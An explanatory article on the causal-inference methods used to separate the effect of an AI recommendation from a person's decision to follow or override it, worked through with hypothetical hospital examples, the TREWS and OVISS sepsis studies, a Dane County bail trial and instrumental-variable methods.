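# Separating the contribution of an AI recommendation from the human decision to follow or override it

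## When an algorithm recommends and a person decides

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an action and a person makes the final choice. Judges see risk scores before they set bail, and doctors see alerts before they prescribe. Either may follow the advice, change it or ignore it. This makes the advice hard to evaluate, because the result of a case reflects the recommendation, the person's own judgement and their choice of when to follow the recommendation. To separate these influences, researchers use methods from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened had someone chosen differently.

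Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure who arrived by ambulance at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and protocol then called for intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, the nurse assigned to her, noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing to keep pace, and Hart warned that so much fluid might flood her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

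If the woman did well, that would tell us little about the alert. Nobody gave her the fluids, so nobody found out whether they would have harmed her, as Hart believed they could. The alert may still have helped by speeding up her care, even though Hart overrode it. If Hart had instead given the fluids and she had recovered, he might have done the same without the alert, since low blood pressure is a common reason to give fluids. In that case, the AI system would not have contributed to her recovery.

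Both puzzles depend on things that did not happen: the treatment nobody gave, and the choice the staff would have made without the alert. A symbol for each is useful.

### Potential outcomes and potential decisions

R is the action the algorithm recommends, D is the person's decision and Y is the outcome. For R and D, 1 means treating the patient and 0 means not treating. Y = 1 means the patient recovers. Z = 1 if the person sees the recommendation, and Z = 0 if it is hidden.

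R exists even if no one sees it, because a hospital can run its model in the background and store the recommendations. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes such a tool as "silently deployed". A silent recommendation is one that the hospital records but does not show.

Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, and the effect of treatment on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same patient, so researchers have to compare different individuals, as Imbens and Angrist (1994) note.

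The same notation applies to the person's decision. D(0) is the unaided decision, the one the person would make on this case without seeing the recommendation, and D(1) is the aided decision, the one the same person would make on the same case after seeing it. The 1 in D(1) means that the person saw the recommendation, whereas the 1 in Y(1) means that the patient got the treatment. For each case, the records contain the decision D = D(Z) and the outcome Y = Y(D), which are only one of the two potential decisions and one of the two potential outcomes.

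An analyst cannot find out how a loan officer who had an algorithm's advice would have decided without it. Algorithms are easier to study because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, an analyst can go back over old cases and compute what an algorithm would have recommended on each.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, illustrates the notation. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must post cash bail or may go free on a signed promise to return. Court staff computed a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, for every case. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report that staff gave the judge the printout, with its recommendation, only when the last digit of the case number was even. Z was therefore as good as random, and every odd-numbered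 case had a recommendation that the judge did not see.

The judge also knew things that the assessment did not use. Its scores came from criminal history and age, while the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and years in the area. Information that the decision-maker has and the algorithm lacks is called private information. The catheter in Hart's case counts as private information only if the sepsis model had no data on it. But Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models work mostly from electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions.

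Writing the outcome as Y(d), without Z, assumes that showing the advice affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. Statisticians call this the exclusion restriction. Imai and colleagues find it reasonable for bail, since an arrested person would not care, and might not know, whether the judge had a printout. The assumption seems less plausible in the emergency room, because the alert also made everyone work faster.

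### One thousand patients

In a hypothetical hospital, a system recommends treatment for 1,000 patients, so R = 1 for all of them. Doctors make the decisions, and the patients fall into three groups according to what their doctors would do.

| Group | Patients | Unaided decision, D(0) | Aided decision, D(1) | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated either way | 500 | Treat | Treat | 80% | Not needed |
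| Treated only on advice | 200 | Do not treat | Treat | 70% | 60% |
| Untreated either way | 300 | Do not treat | Do not treat | 45% | 40% |

The percentage is missing deliberately. None of the calculations below uses it, so every figure would be the same whether treatment helps those 500 patients greatly or not at all.

An analyst with the hospital's records would probably begin by comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with patients whose doctors overrode it. With the advice on display, doctors treat 700 patients. Of the 500 whom they would have treated anyway, 400 recover, and of the 200 treated only on advice, 140 recover. That makes 540 out of 700, or 77.1%. Among the 300 overrides, 120 recover, or 40%. In symbols the gap is

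E[Y | D = R, Z = 1] − E[Y | D ≠ R, Z = 1] = 77.1% − 40% = 37.1 points,

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among cases where".

Lack of treatment accounts for only 5 of those 37 points, because treating the 300 untreated patients would have raised their rate from 40% to 45%. The other 32 points arise because these patients had worse prospects than the rest even with the same treatment. The full gap therefore should not be credited to the advice or blamed on the doctors who overrode it.

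For the effect of showing the advice, compare the whole hospital with itself. If the advice stays hidden, the same 400 recover among those whom doctors treat anyway, 120 of the 200 recover without treatment, and 120 of the last 300 recover as before. The total is 640. With the advice on display it is 660. So

E[Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))] = 66% − 64% = 2 points.

Trialists call this the intention-to-treat effect, and it is the figure that matters to an administrator deciding whether to switch the display on. The administrator can estimate it by showing the advice on a random half of cases and taking the difference between the two halves' average outcomes. The effect looks small next to 37 points, partly because the average includes 800 patients whose treatment never changed.

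All 20 extra recoveries come from the 200 patients in the middle row. These are the compliers: cases in which seeing the advice changes the decision to the recommended one. For them, following the advice means treatment instead of no treatment, and the effect is

E[Y(R) − Y(1 − R) | D(0) ≠ R, D(1) = R] = 70% − 60% = 10 points.

An analyst can't identify these patients individually but can calculate how many there are. When the advice is shown, the records of a complier and a patient whose doctor would have treated anyway both show advice to treat followed by treatment. Doctors' decisions match the recommendation for 500 patients when it is hidden and 700 when it is shown, a rise of 20 percentage points. Dividing the 2-point effect of showing the advice by 0.20 recovers the 10-point effect. Wang and Baiocchi derive this ratio by adapting a method for imperfectly followed treatments that goes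 back to Imbens and Angrist. The ratio requires both exclusion and monotonicity, which is the assumption that advice never pushes a decision away from the recommended action.

Of 700 recommendations that doctors "followed", only 200 changed the decision. Agreement means that the decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. Adherence is agreement with a recommendation that the person saw, and an override is a decision against such a recommendation. Neither agreement nor adherence implies that the recommendation influenced the decision.

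Terms vary between papers. Wang and Baiocchi call the compliers "yielding" cases, the other two groups "always aligned" and "never aligned", and the cases that monotonicity rules out "contrarian". *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses "comply" more broadly, for a person who would adopt the recommendation whatever it was. In that sense, someone can comply with advice to do what they were about to do anyway. Here, a complier is always a case in which the decision changed.

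The Dane County judge often made the decision the assessment recommended without having seen it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge agreed with the assessment about 5.6 percentage points more often with the printout than without it. According to counts in the paper's 2024 version, the decision matched a hidden recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) and a visible one in 716 of 948 (75.5%). If the printout never led the judge away from the recommendation, about 54 of those 716 matches were compliers, meaning cases where the judge followed the recommendation only because of the printout. That estimate is rough because the 5.6-point difference has a standard error of 2.0 points, but the 75.5% adherence rate is plainly a poor guide to how much the assessment influenced the judge.

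### Taking the doctor out

The remaining quantity is E[Y(R)], the performance of AI-alone, a hypothetical system in which every recommendation takes effect without human choice. In the example, AI-alone treats all 1,000 patients, and 675 recover (400, 140 and 135 in the three groups). Its recovery rate is therefore 67.5%, compared with 66% for doctors who see the advice, so the doctors' overrides result in 15 fewer recoveries.

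McLaughlin and Spiess build their account of advice around this comparison. They split the value of a set of recommendations into what direct implementation would achieve and what people add or subtract by deviating. When the system makes a recommendation on every case, the split is

E[Y(D(1))] = E[Y(R)] + E[Y(D(1)) − Y(R)],

or 66 = 67.5 − 1.5. The last term can have either sign. A doctor may use private information to escape a bad recommendation, or may throw away a good one.

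In a variant of this example, the only difference is that the 300 patients whom doctors leave untreated would recover just 35% of the time with treatment, instead of 45%. Perhaps, like the woman in Henderson, they have a condition that makes the standard treatment dangerous. AI-alone would still treat them and save 105, while the doctors save 120 by leaving them untreated.

| Quantity | 300 overrides would recover 45% of the time with treatment | 300 overrides would recover 35% of the time with treatment |
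|---|---|---|
| Gap between followed and overridden advice | 37.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Effect of showing the advice | 2 points | 2 points |
| Effect of following it, among compliers | 10 points | 10 points |
| Recovery with doctors alone | 64% | 64% |
| Recovery with doctors who see the advice | 66% | 66% |
| Recovery with AI-alone | 67.5% | 64.5% |

AI-alone falls to 64.5%, and the overrides now gain 15 recoveries instead of losing 15. AI-alone still does slightly better than doctors without advice, so in this version the best arrangement is to show doctors the recommendation and let them override it.

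Everything else in the table is the same in both columns. The hospital's records would be identical, including the poor 40% recovery rate among overrides, and so would the results of a randomized trial of the display. No doctor in either arm treats those 300 patients, so their recovery rate with treatment is not in the data. It could be anything from 0 to 100%, which would put the AI-alone recovery rate anywhere from 54% to 84%. The doctors' discretion helps if the true rate for those patients is below 40% and hurts if it is above.

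Some studies avoid this problem by using tasks where the researchers already know the right answer in every case, so they can score the algorithm alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that reported results for people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of them. But in a court or a hospital, researchers usually don't know the right answer. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the same three systems on the Dane County data, but they can establish only a range for AI alone, because the trial had no arm in which decisions were based solely on the assessment.

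This obstacle is known as the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. Researchers learn whether a defendant skips court only if the judge released that defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample of the accused. As a result, only one kind of disagreement between a person and an algorithm can be checked. As a graduate student, D'Amour consulted for a company that wanted to test a lending algorithm on its loan officers' past decisions. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan and the algorithm predicted default, but there were no such records when an officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved.

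## Why followed and overridden advice cannot simply be compared

A hospital usually knows which patients died, whether their doctors followed the AI's advice or overrode it. Even with complete records, comparing the two groups can make advice that has no effect on outcomes appear highly beneficial.

Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for 1,000 patients and doesn't affect anyone's survival. Half of them are on a well-staffed ward, where 10% die, and half on an overstretched ward, where 20% die. Staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on the first ward and 40% on the second.

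| Ward | Confirmed alerts | Deaths | Unconfirmed alerts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Overstretched | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| Both | 600 | 80 (13.3%) | 400 | 70 (17.5%) |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower among patients with confirmed alerts, but within each ward it is the same whether or not the alert was confirmed. Staff who had time to answer alerts also had time for the rest of their work.

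Private information can also produce a gap. A doctor who knows that a dying patient wants only comfort care will override a recommendation for aggressive treatment, and the patient's death will then make overriding look worse. Differences in severity can shift the gap in either direction. If the two rows were gravely ill and mildly ill patients instead of two wards, and staff mostly confirmed alerts for the gravely ill, mortality could be 4.2 points *higher* after confirmation, which would make the same useless alert look dangerous.

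### The selection term

Let Y = 1 mean that the patient survives. To split the gap, add and subtract E[Y(R) | D ≠ R, Z = 1], the survival rate that the overridden cases would have had if their doctors had followed the advice:

Cases in which a person follows an AI recommendation may differ from cases in which they override it, so a difference in average outcomes cannot be attributed to the decision alone. Let R be the AI's binary recommendation, D the person's decision, and Y(d) the outcome under decision d, with Z = 1 when the person sees the recommendation. The difference in average outcomes then has two parts:

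E[Y | D = R, Z = 1] − E[Y | D ≠ R, Z = 1]
= E[Y(R) − Y(1 − R) | D ≠ R, Z = 1]
+ {E[Y(R) | D = R, Z = 1] − E[Y(R) | D ≠ R, Z = 1]}.

The first term on the right is the average effect of following rather than overriding the recommendation, among cases where it was overridden. The second is the difference in average outcomes that would remain between the two groups if the recommendation were followed in every case.

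The second line is the effect of following the advice in the cases where doctors overrode it. The expression in braces is the selection term. It compares how the two groups would fare if every recommendation were carried out, so any difference comes from which cases ended up in which group.

The selection term is positive when the followed cases had better prospects to begin with, as on the well-staffed ward, and negative when doctors mainly follow advice on their sickest patients. It can hide the sign of the effect entirely, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, where the gap was the same whether the effect was 5 points or −5. (An analyst can also define the effect for the followed cases. The selection term then compares the two groups' prospects under the action the algorithm advised against.)

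### Patients who took their placebo

Medical statisticians ran into this problem in 1980, with pills in place of advice. The Coronary Drug Project had randomly assigned 8,341 men with a previous heart attack to one of several drugs or to a placebo. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the five-year mortality for the placebo and for clofibrate, a drug that alters blood fats:

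| | Took at least 80% of their pills | Took fewer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

Men who faithfully took a placebo did as well as men who faithfully took clofibrate. If an inert pill cannot prevent deaths, the 13.1-point gap in the placebo row is entirely due to selection. The gap of almost ten points in the clofibrate row therefore does not show that taking the drug properly cut mortality.

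Epidemiologists call this the healthy-adherer effect. People who take their medicine reliably tend to do better for reasons unrelated to the medicine. The effect appeared again in a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, where 5.1% of the men and women who took their placebo reliably died, against 22.0% of those who did not. A meta-analysis cited by the James Lind Library found nearly the same odds ratio for death with good adherence to a placebo (0.56) as to a drug (0.55). According to *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, one study linked adherence to fewer car and workplace accidents.

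Careful habits are one explanation for the gap. Another is that failing health may cause a man to stop taking his pills. Data from the first visit would not show a decline that happened during the trial, so adjusting for those data may not remove the gap. The original analysts adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start, and the gap barely changed. Many statisticians took this as proof that nobody could repair such comparisons.

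Murray and Hernán (2018) disagree in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. They had already reanalysed the placebo group in 2016, using health data from the men's follow-up visits as well as the first visit. Their method, inverse-probability weighting, starts with a model that predicts from a man's history whether he will take his pills in the next four months. A man who kept taking them when his record suggested he would stop gets extra weight, because he stands in for similar men who did stop. If the record contains everything that affects both adherence and survival, the weighted groups are comparable.

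The 2016 analysis cut the gap from 10.9 points to 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.0. The 2018 version, which also used the timing of deaths, reduced the main estimate to 0.01 points, but its interval, from −12.2 to 13.2, includes the original gap. The 2016 result is the better evidence that adjustment worked because its interval excludes the original gap.

Murray and Hernán conclude that adjustment can work when researchers have rich data from before and after randomization. They also had the unusual advantage of knowing the right answer. A placebo should have no effect on mortality, so they could check how close their estimate came to zero. A hospital that studies the alerts its doctors followed can't check its estimate this way because it doesn't know the true effect.

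### The TREWS sepsis alert

The best-known comparison of this kind for an AI system concerns TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which checks patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis. When it raises an alert, a clinician can open a page and enter whether the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

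Roy Adams and colleagues published the mortality study in 2022. TREWS had monitored about 590,000 patient encounters, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics. They compared mortality between patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours and all the others. After adjustment for how patients presented and how ill they were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those with prompt confirmation. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) give the same figure in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports a relative reduction of 18.7%. Together the two figures imply adjusted mortality of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it.

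The comparison group included cases in which nobody opened the alert in time and cases in which a clinician looked at it and wrongly decided that the patient did not have sepsis. Alerts were displayed in both groups (Z = 1), so the study had no silent recommendations to compare with. Some of the clinicians who confirmed an alert probably suspected sepsis already. Even with perfect adjustment, the study would therefore have measured the benefit of recognizing sepsis promptly rather than the benefit of the alert.

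The two groups also differed in ways that affect survival. Clinicians at these hospitals were less likely to answer an alert promptly after a day with many alerts, and more likely to dismiss one in the evening or at night. Emergency department staff answered more promptly than others. Clinicians also dismissed more alerts when the patient was severely ill or lacked the typical signs of sepsis. The researchers could adjust for severity as the record measured it. But a doctor told Henry and colleagues that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", and a statistical adjustment based on the same record can't account for what the record leaves out either.

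Adams, who specializes in causal inference, told Freethink that a broad team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. The researchers described the result as an association, and Freethink gives one possible explanation, that a patient whose alert waited more than three hours may have had an overwhelmed care team. Patients with promptly confirmed alerts also got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner. This is a plausible mechanism, but it is weaker support than it seems, because a clinician who believes that a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, even if the alert did not influence that belief.

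Some later papers have described the result less carefully than the researchers did. Hadweh and colleagues write that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted on alerts, and treat the study as evidence that such a system can improve outcomes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, they rate the study's analysis at high risk of bias, though their checklist was designed for prediction models and is not ideal for judging a causal claim. The 3.3-point gap may well include some real benefit, but the study can't show how much, and the invented wards above had a larger gap with no benefit at all.

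### Agreeing with an algorithm nobody saw

Researchers can make a similar comparison without deploying an algorithm. They compute what it would have recommended for past patients, then check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to do the same thing. This is evaluation by concordance with a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation. The doctors saw no advice (Z = 0), so a match shows agreement with the algorithm rather than adherence to it.

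The "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, made this approach famous. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns how to choose actions from the rewards that follow them, to suggest doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Hadweh and colleagues note that mortality in past records was lower where doctors' decisions matched its suggestions, but that no prospective trial had confirmed the finding.

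Whether a doctor's dose matches the recommended one depends partly on the patient's condition. A policy of never giving vasopressors would agree with doctors mostly on patients who don't need them, and those patients are less likely to die. Adjusting for severity is supposed to remove this advantage, but critics doubted that it could. In their 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare, Omer Gottesman and colleagues urged readers of such studies to ask whether the algorithm had access to every variable that influenced the doctors. They also advised checking how many patients had been treated as the policy recommends, since even a huge database may contain very few.

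The most careful recent study of this type is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). Patients in septic shock, when sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, usually get norepinephrine first. OVISS examined when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers trained a model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested its rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of the test patients would have received vasopressin, while doctors gave it to 31%.

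One of their two tests estimated the average reward if the rule had been in charge, where the reward combined survival with measures such as blood pressure. For a patient's stay, let s be the patient's recorded state in each hour and a the action the doctors took. Importance sampling gives the stay a weight

w = ∏ π(a | s) / b(a | s),

where π is the probability that the rule would take that action, b is the probability that doctors would, and ∏ multiplies the ratios over all hours. The weighted average of the rewards is then the estimate for the rule. Stays that resemble what the rule would have done count most, and because so many ratios are multiplied together, a few stays can dominate. The rule came out ahead of the doctors by 31 reward units overall (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients whom the researchers had held back for testing, the interval ran from −48 to 129.

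The other test compared deaths directly. For each hour, the researchers checked whether the doctor's decision on starting vasopressin matched the rule's. They used inverse-probability weighting, as Murray and Hernán did, to adjust for vital signs, laboratory results and other treatments as these changed. Agreement was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). However, among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended starting vasopressin and doctors also started it at some point, the two times fell in the same hour for only 338.

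The records lacked the source of the infection and the time at which doctors brought that source under control, for instance by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues answer this objection with an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Death was common in these patients, so the risk ratio is usually approximated by the square root of the odds ratio, which turns 0.81 into 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, and E is 1.46. To account for the whole association, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 1.46 with both agreement and death, after adjustment for everything already in the model. The same formula gives only about 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. Prompt control of an infection or a vigilant team might plausibly matter that much.

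Their other defences vary in strength. Agreement with the AI's rule had no clear association with whether patients died in odd or even hours, but this is a poor test for hidden severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd hour. Agreement with three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine passes a high dose, was associated with higher mortality. This is more reassuring, because agreement with a rule is evidently not always associated with lower mortality. But the link between agreement with the AI's rule and mortality lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

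Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding could have affected their results and say that bedside use would require randomized trials. They also suggest that early vasopressin might be associated with better survival because it reflects "increased clinical vigilance and aggressive monitoring". That effect belongs in the selection term, because a hospital could adopt the rule without its staff becoming more vigilant.

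A much smaller study shows how easily a measure of adherence can reflect the severity of patients' illness. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol said to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. Patients who never needed that much norepinephrine and never got vasopressin counted as adherent, and the study's percentages imply that they made up at least 63 of the 98 adherent patients. After adjustment for severity and other factors, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high without adherence, but de Nadal warns against reading this as causal.

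There is now stronger evidence on vasopressin than these associations. Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), so *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, called the OVISS benefit "above expectations". In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* reported on a study of 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals that found no benefit from starting vasopressin early. This appears to be the trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*. That trial assigned whole hospitals to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine-equivalent dose reached either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but doctors could still depart from the assigned strategy for individual patients.

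The trial tested two fixed thresholds, so it does not refute the OVISS rule, which also uses organ failure, blood lactate and the time since shock began. The rule might identify the patients who benefit from an early start. But it differed most conspicuously from ordinary practice in recommending vasopressin sooner and for far more patients, and when hospitals started it sooner, survival did not improve.

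## The effect of showing advice and the effect of following it

Doctors in the vasopressin trial could depart from their hospital's strategy, so the trial measured the effect of a hospital adopting a strategy, which may differ from the effect of every doctor following it. Similarly, a trial that randomizes whether doctors see AI advice measures the effect of showing the advice. Doctors who see it still choose which recommendations to follow, so a comparison of followed and overridden cases is as subject to selection bias as it would be without a trial.

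### The draft lottery

Economists encountered this gap when they studied military service. During the Vietnam War, the US government gave each date of birth a random lottery number and drafted men with low numbers first. Joshua Angrist used the lottery to estimate how service affected men's later earnings. Veterans differ from other men in many ways, since some volunteered and some men with low numbers never served. But men with low numbers differ from men with high numbers only by chance, and more of them served. The difference in average earnings between these two groups, divided by the difference in the share who served, estimates the effect of service on earnings.

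Economists call the lottery number an instrumental variable, or instrument, because it shifts the decision under study and has no other link to the outcome. In *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved that the ratio measures the average effect on men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one. It does not measure the effect on men who would have volunteered anyway. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993) built on this result in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*. Their 1996 journal version sorts people into compliers, always-takers, never-takers and defiers, who do the reverse of what the instrument encourages.

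With AI advice, the display takes the place of the lottery number and the doctor's decision takes the place of service. Consider only patients for whom the system recommends treatment (R = 1), and write τ = Y(1) − Y(0) for the effect of treatment on a patient. The difference between the arms is

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))] = E[τ × (D(1) − D(0))].

The last step relies on exclusion, which means that a patient whose treatment doesn't change has the same outcome in both arms. D(1) − D(0) equals 1 for compliers and 0 for patients whose doctors would do the same thing either way. It equals −1 for contrarian cases, in which a doctor would have treated the patient but decides against it after seeing the advice to treat. So

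effect on outcomes = P(complier) × E[τ | complier] − P(contrarian) × E[τ | contrarian],

effect on decisions = P(complier) − P(contrarian).

Under monotonicity, there are no contrarians, so dividing the effect on outcomes by the effect on decisions gives E[τ | complier], the average effect of treatment among compliers. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, this effect was 10 points.

Wang and Baiocchi show how to calculate the compliers' average characteristics, although the ratio doesn't show which patients are compliers. Suppose the 1,000 patients have an average age of 68. When the advice is hidden, doctors treat only the 500 patients they would treat anyway, whose average age is 60. When the advice is shown, doctors leave untreated only the 300 patients they wouldn't treat either way, whose average age is 80. For the overall average to be 68, the remaining 200 patients, the compliers,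 must have an average age of 70. A hospital can use such a profile to judge how closely the compliers resemble the patients it wants to know about.

### Advice to treat and advice not to treat

Most systems also recommend against treatment for some patients. Among those patients, a complier is someone who goes untreated because the doctor saw the advice.

Suppose the hospital has another 1,000 patients for whom R = 0. Doctors treat 100 of them whatever the system recommends, never treat 750, and treat the remaining 150 only if the advice is hidden. Of those 150, 50% would recover with treatment and 70% without it. The table compares hiding the advice for everyone with showing it for everyone.

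| | Advice to treat | Advice not to treat | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Treated, advice hidden | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| Treated, advice shown | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Recovered, advice hidden | 640 | 725 | 1,365 |
| Recovered, advice shown | 660 | 755 | 1,415 |
| Change in recoveries ÷ change in treatments | 20 ÷ 200 = 10 points | 30 ÷ −150 = −20 points | 50 ÷ 50 = 100 points |

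The first two ratios are correct. Treatment helps the patients whom the advice moves into it and harms those whom the advice moves out of it, so the advice is right for both groups. The pooled ratio is wrong because it implies that treatment saves every patient who gets it and that none would recover without it. The advice changed treatment for 350 patients, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the pooled ratio divides the 50 extra recoveries by a net increase of only 50 treatments. If the advice had moved 200 patients out of treatment instead of 150, the net change would have been zero and the ratio undefined.

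Wang and Baiocchi avoid the cancellation by counting agreement with the recommendation instead of treatment. Agreement rises by 350 cases, so the average benefit of following the advice, across both kinds of complier, is 50 ÷ 350, or 14.3 points. This average is meaningful, but it could combine harmful advice to treat with excellent advice not to treat. Calculating a separate ratio for each kind of advice would show whether it does.

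The Dane County trial shows this cancellation in real decisions. In Imai and colleagues' counts, the judge released 74.8% of people on a signature when the printout was hidden and 74.4% when it was available. The judge's agreement with the assessment rose by 5.6 percentage points, so the printout had an effect that the release rates alone don't show. If none of the decisions were contrarian, the printout moved roughly 3% of cases towards cash bail and slightly fewer away from it.

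Even the agreement ratio would be misleading if the outcome were missed court dates. Following advice to demand cash should reduce them and following advice to release should increase them, so the two effects would cancel in the numerator. Separate ratios for each kind of advice would fix that but would be very imprecise, because dividing by a small change in decisions magnifies chance differences. People missed court in 29.3% of cases without the printout and 29.7% with it. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points either way, and dividing by 0.056 increases it to more than 70 points.

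### Responses to a recommendation

In the November 2026 version of their paper, McLaughlin and Spiess use the recommendation as the instrument. They ask what a person would decide on the same case after a recommendation to treat, a recommendation not to treat, or no recommendation. With two possible decisions in each of the three situations, there are eight possible patterns, which they group into four response types.

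| Response type | Advice not to treat | No recommendation | Advice to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Own choice | Own choice | Own choice |
| Comply | Do not treat | Own choice | Treat |
| Defy | Treat | Own choice | Do not treat |
| Change | Opposite of own choice | Own choice | Opposite of own choice |

The oddest type, "change", would describe a doctor who planned not to treat a patient but starts treatment after any recommendation at all, perhaps because the doctor reads every message about a patient as a warning. McLaughlin and Spiess rule out "defy" and "change" by assuming monotonicity. They argue that such responses usually make sense only if the algorithm is badly designed or the person has adversarial incentives. For example, a manager might reasonably defy a system that recommended hiring bad candidates.

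A system recommends treatment for patients who appear to need it, so its recommendations are not random. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore apply the instrument only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. A trial that randomizes whether the recommendation is shown, as in Dane County, doesn't need this restriction.

If people only ever ignore or comply, the value of advised decisions splits into three terms:

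E[Y(D(1))] = E[Y(D(0))] + P(moved in) × E[τ | moved in] − P(moved out) × E[τ | moved out].

The first term is what doctors achieve without the advice. The second adds the treatment effects of patients who get treatment only because the system recommended it. The third subtracts the treatment effects of patients who lose treatment because the system recommended against it. If treatment would have harmed those patients, its effect is negative, and subtracting it is a gain. For the 2,000 patients, in percentage points,

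70.75 = 68.25 + 0.10 × 10 − 0.075 × (−20).

The advice to treat contributes 1 point and the advice not to treat contributes 1.5.

McLaughlin and Spiess define the first term slightly differently, as the decisions people make when a system is in use but gives no recommendation on the case at hand. These may differ from the decisions people would make if the system did not exist. For example, a doctor used to sepsis alerts may be reassured when none appears. In a trial, doctors in the hidden arm therefore need to know that the advice has been withheld.

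The decomposition implies that a system can do harm by recommending a treatment that it should choose if it acted alone. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Without advice, doctors treat 80 of them, and treatment raises each one's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. The doctors leave the other 20 untreated because of something not in the records, and treatment would lower those patients' chances by 30 points. The average effect is (80 × 20 − 20 × 30) ÷ 100 = 10 points, so a system acting alone should treat all 100. Recommending treatment to the doctors, however, changes nothing for the 80 and lowers the chance of recovery for any of the 20 who become compliers. The system should therefore give no recommendation for these 100 patients.

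### When advice does more than change the decision

Showing advice at random does not guarantee exclusion. Imbens and Angrist make this point about instruments in general, and the draft lottery illustrates it. If men with low lottery numbers stayed in college to avoid the army, their degrees may have raised their earnings without any military service. The lottery would still be random, but the ratio would include the value of the degrees in the effect of service.

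McLaughlin and Spiess say exclusion fails when a recommendation changes how someone carries out a decision, or when the recorded decision omits something that matters, such as effort or timing. Imai and colleagues find exclusion otherwise plausible for bail, but they identify a possible violation of this kind. Their analysis covers only bail, and a judge can also attach conditions such as monitoring to a release. If the printout prompted the judge to order monitoring for someone who was getting a signature bond anyway, the recorded decision would stay the same, but the person's behaviour might change.

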